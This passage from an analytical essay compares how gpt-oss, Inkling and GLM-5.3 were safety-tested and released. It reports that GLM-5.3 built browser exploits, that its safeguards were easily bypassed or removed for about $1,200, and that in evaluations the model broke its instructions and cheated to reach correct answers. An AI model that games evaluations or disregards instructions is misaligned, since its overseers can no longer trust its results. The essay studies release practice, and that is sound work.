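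Anthropic published the harshest assessment on 29 September. It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that the company had given only to trusted defenders since April because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 per cent and Mythos Preview at 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none. With so few successes, chance could easily explain the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

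GLM-5.3 looks better in these results than in Z.ai's own comparison with Claude Fable 5, partly because Mythos Preview is an older model. The results also suggest that open models took between four and five months, by Anthropic's measure, to match that spring's jump in hacking ability. AISI had declined to predict how long this would take.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call the model's safeguards lax. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them 64 to 100 per cent of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200.

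Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3 and benefits when customers distrust open weights, so its choice of comparison deserves scrutiny. Trying the same techniques on other open-weight models would have been more informative, because they also lack the protections of a closed service. Better refusals in GLM-5.3 would have stopped casual misuse but not an attacker with $1,200 and some skill, so the decision to publish the weights mattered more than the quality of the refusals. The finding on capability is easier to trust because CAISI and the Japanese institute, which don't sell AI models, reached similar conclusions.

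Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, later found that GLM-5.3 could carry out some multi-stage attacks. In separate evaluations, the model broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Of the three developers, only Thinking Machines reported hiring outsiders to look for related behaviour before release.

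### The case for defenders

Z.ai argues that GLM-5.3 helps people repair software. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies used it to find 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. More than 1,000 of the flaws were medium to high risk, and some were in Android, Windows and macOS. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code with the model. According to a news story carried by traeai, an open model could make such scanning much cheaper than closed models do.

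Fasano and colleagues agree that the model can help defenders. Anthropic's own restricted-access programme shows how much a head start can achieve, since its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But flaws also have to be repaired, and Z.ai's delay was less than a sixth of the 90 days that security researchers often allow for this. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 at the end of August could search for the same flaws while some were probably still unrepaired.

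In an early warning about the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 17 August that open models with leading hacking skills would probably speed up attacks significantly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be smaller than such warnings imply, and cites the British and American test of Kimi K3 in July. The test is weak support for this view, because GLM-5.3 later built complete attacks of a kind that Kimi K3 had never managed.

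Blanco's *GLM-5.3* reports a stronger argument from Nathan Lambert, who tracks open models. He thinks the case for banning them is weaker because, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, which implied quick and visible damage. It is weaker evidence about slower harm, because attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no account records, and victims can rarely tell which model wrote the code used against them.

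### How the three releases compare

| | gpt-oss | Inkling | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of an altered copy | Refusals removed, then training in biology and hacking | Refusals removed | None in the model card |
| Outsiders involved before release | SecureBio; feedback from METR and others | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research | Chinese universities and security companies |
| Baseline | One closed and three open models, all named | Existing open models, not named | Its predecessor and leading open and closed models, on ability only |
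| Delay | A few weeks, for more safety tests | None announced; Inkling-Small waited for tests | Two weeks |
| Disclosure | A paper with methods, scores and weaknesses | A short model card, then an account without scores | Detailed ability scores, nothing on the safety review |

Two of the three developers tested an altered copy of their model and compared it with existing models, and the second cited the first. A convention might begin this way, but both are American companies that sell access to their models or tools, and both models passed, so neither developer had to do more than run the test. The published comparison was unfavorable only for GLM-5.3, and it led to a two-week delay.

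These three releases can't show how often testing leads a developer to withhold a model. The public may never hear about a model withheld because of its test results, so a study of published models misses the cases in which restraint worked best. Judging by the review from Paskov and colleagues, a typical release also comes with less reported testing than these three.

The three cases show that each part of the routine is practical. A large company published an honest account of its model's worst behaviour and still released it. A start-up found four outside testers for its first model. A Chinese developer postponed a flagship release for safety reasons while competing with Moonshot and DeepSeek. No developer has yet done all three for a model that clearly raised the danger.

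### Other releases in 2026

Moonshot's handling of Kimi K3 in July was the most similar to Z.ai's, since Moonshot also offered the model as a service before the weights were due. Outsiders can learn a good deal about Kimi K3 from the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, and about DeepSeek V4 Pro from the evaluation CAISI published on 1 May, but these can't replace a record of what Moonshot and DeepSeek checked themselves.

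Timing is the easiest part of this to improve. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model on 16 June. The assessment of GLM-5.3 took 20 days. If Z.ai had given a government tester the weights on 14 August and waited three weeks instead of two, a full outside assessment could have been ready around the time of release. A Chinese company might reasonably refuse to send unreleased weights to an American agency, but a Chinese institute could do the same work just as quickly.

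Z.ai also treated its models differently. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that the company had published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash by 27 August, after testing it anonymously as Ox Alpha. Anonymous trials let a developer see how people use a model, but they do not replace a tampering evaluation.

Other developers have adopted parts of the routine. The Apertus team tested altered copies, and Reflection plans to finish safety testing before publishing Beam's weights. Any developer that now compares its model with existing ones will have GLM-5.3 in the baseline. It could truthfully report no material added risk, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling, even if its new model is as good at hacking as GLM-5.3.
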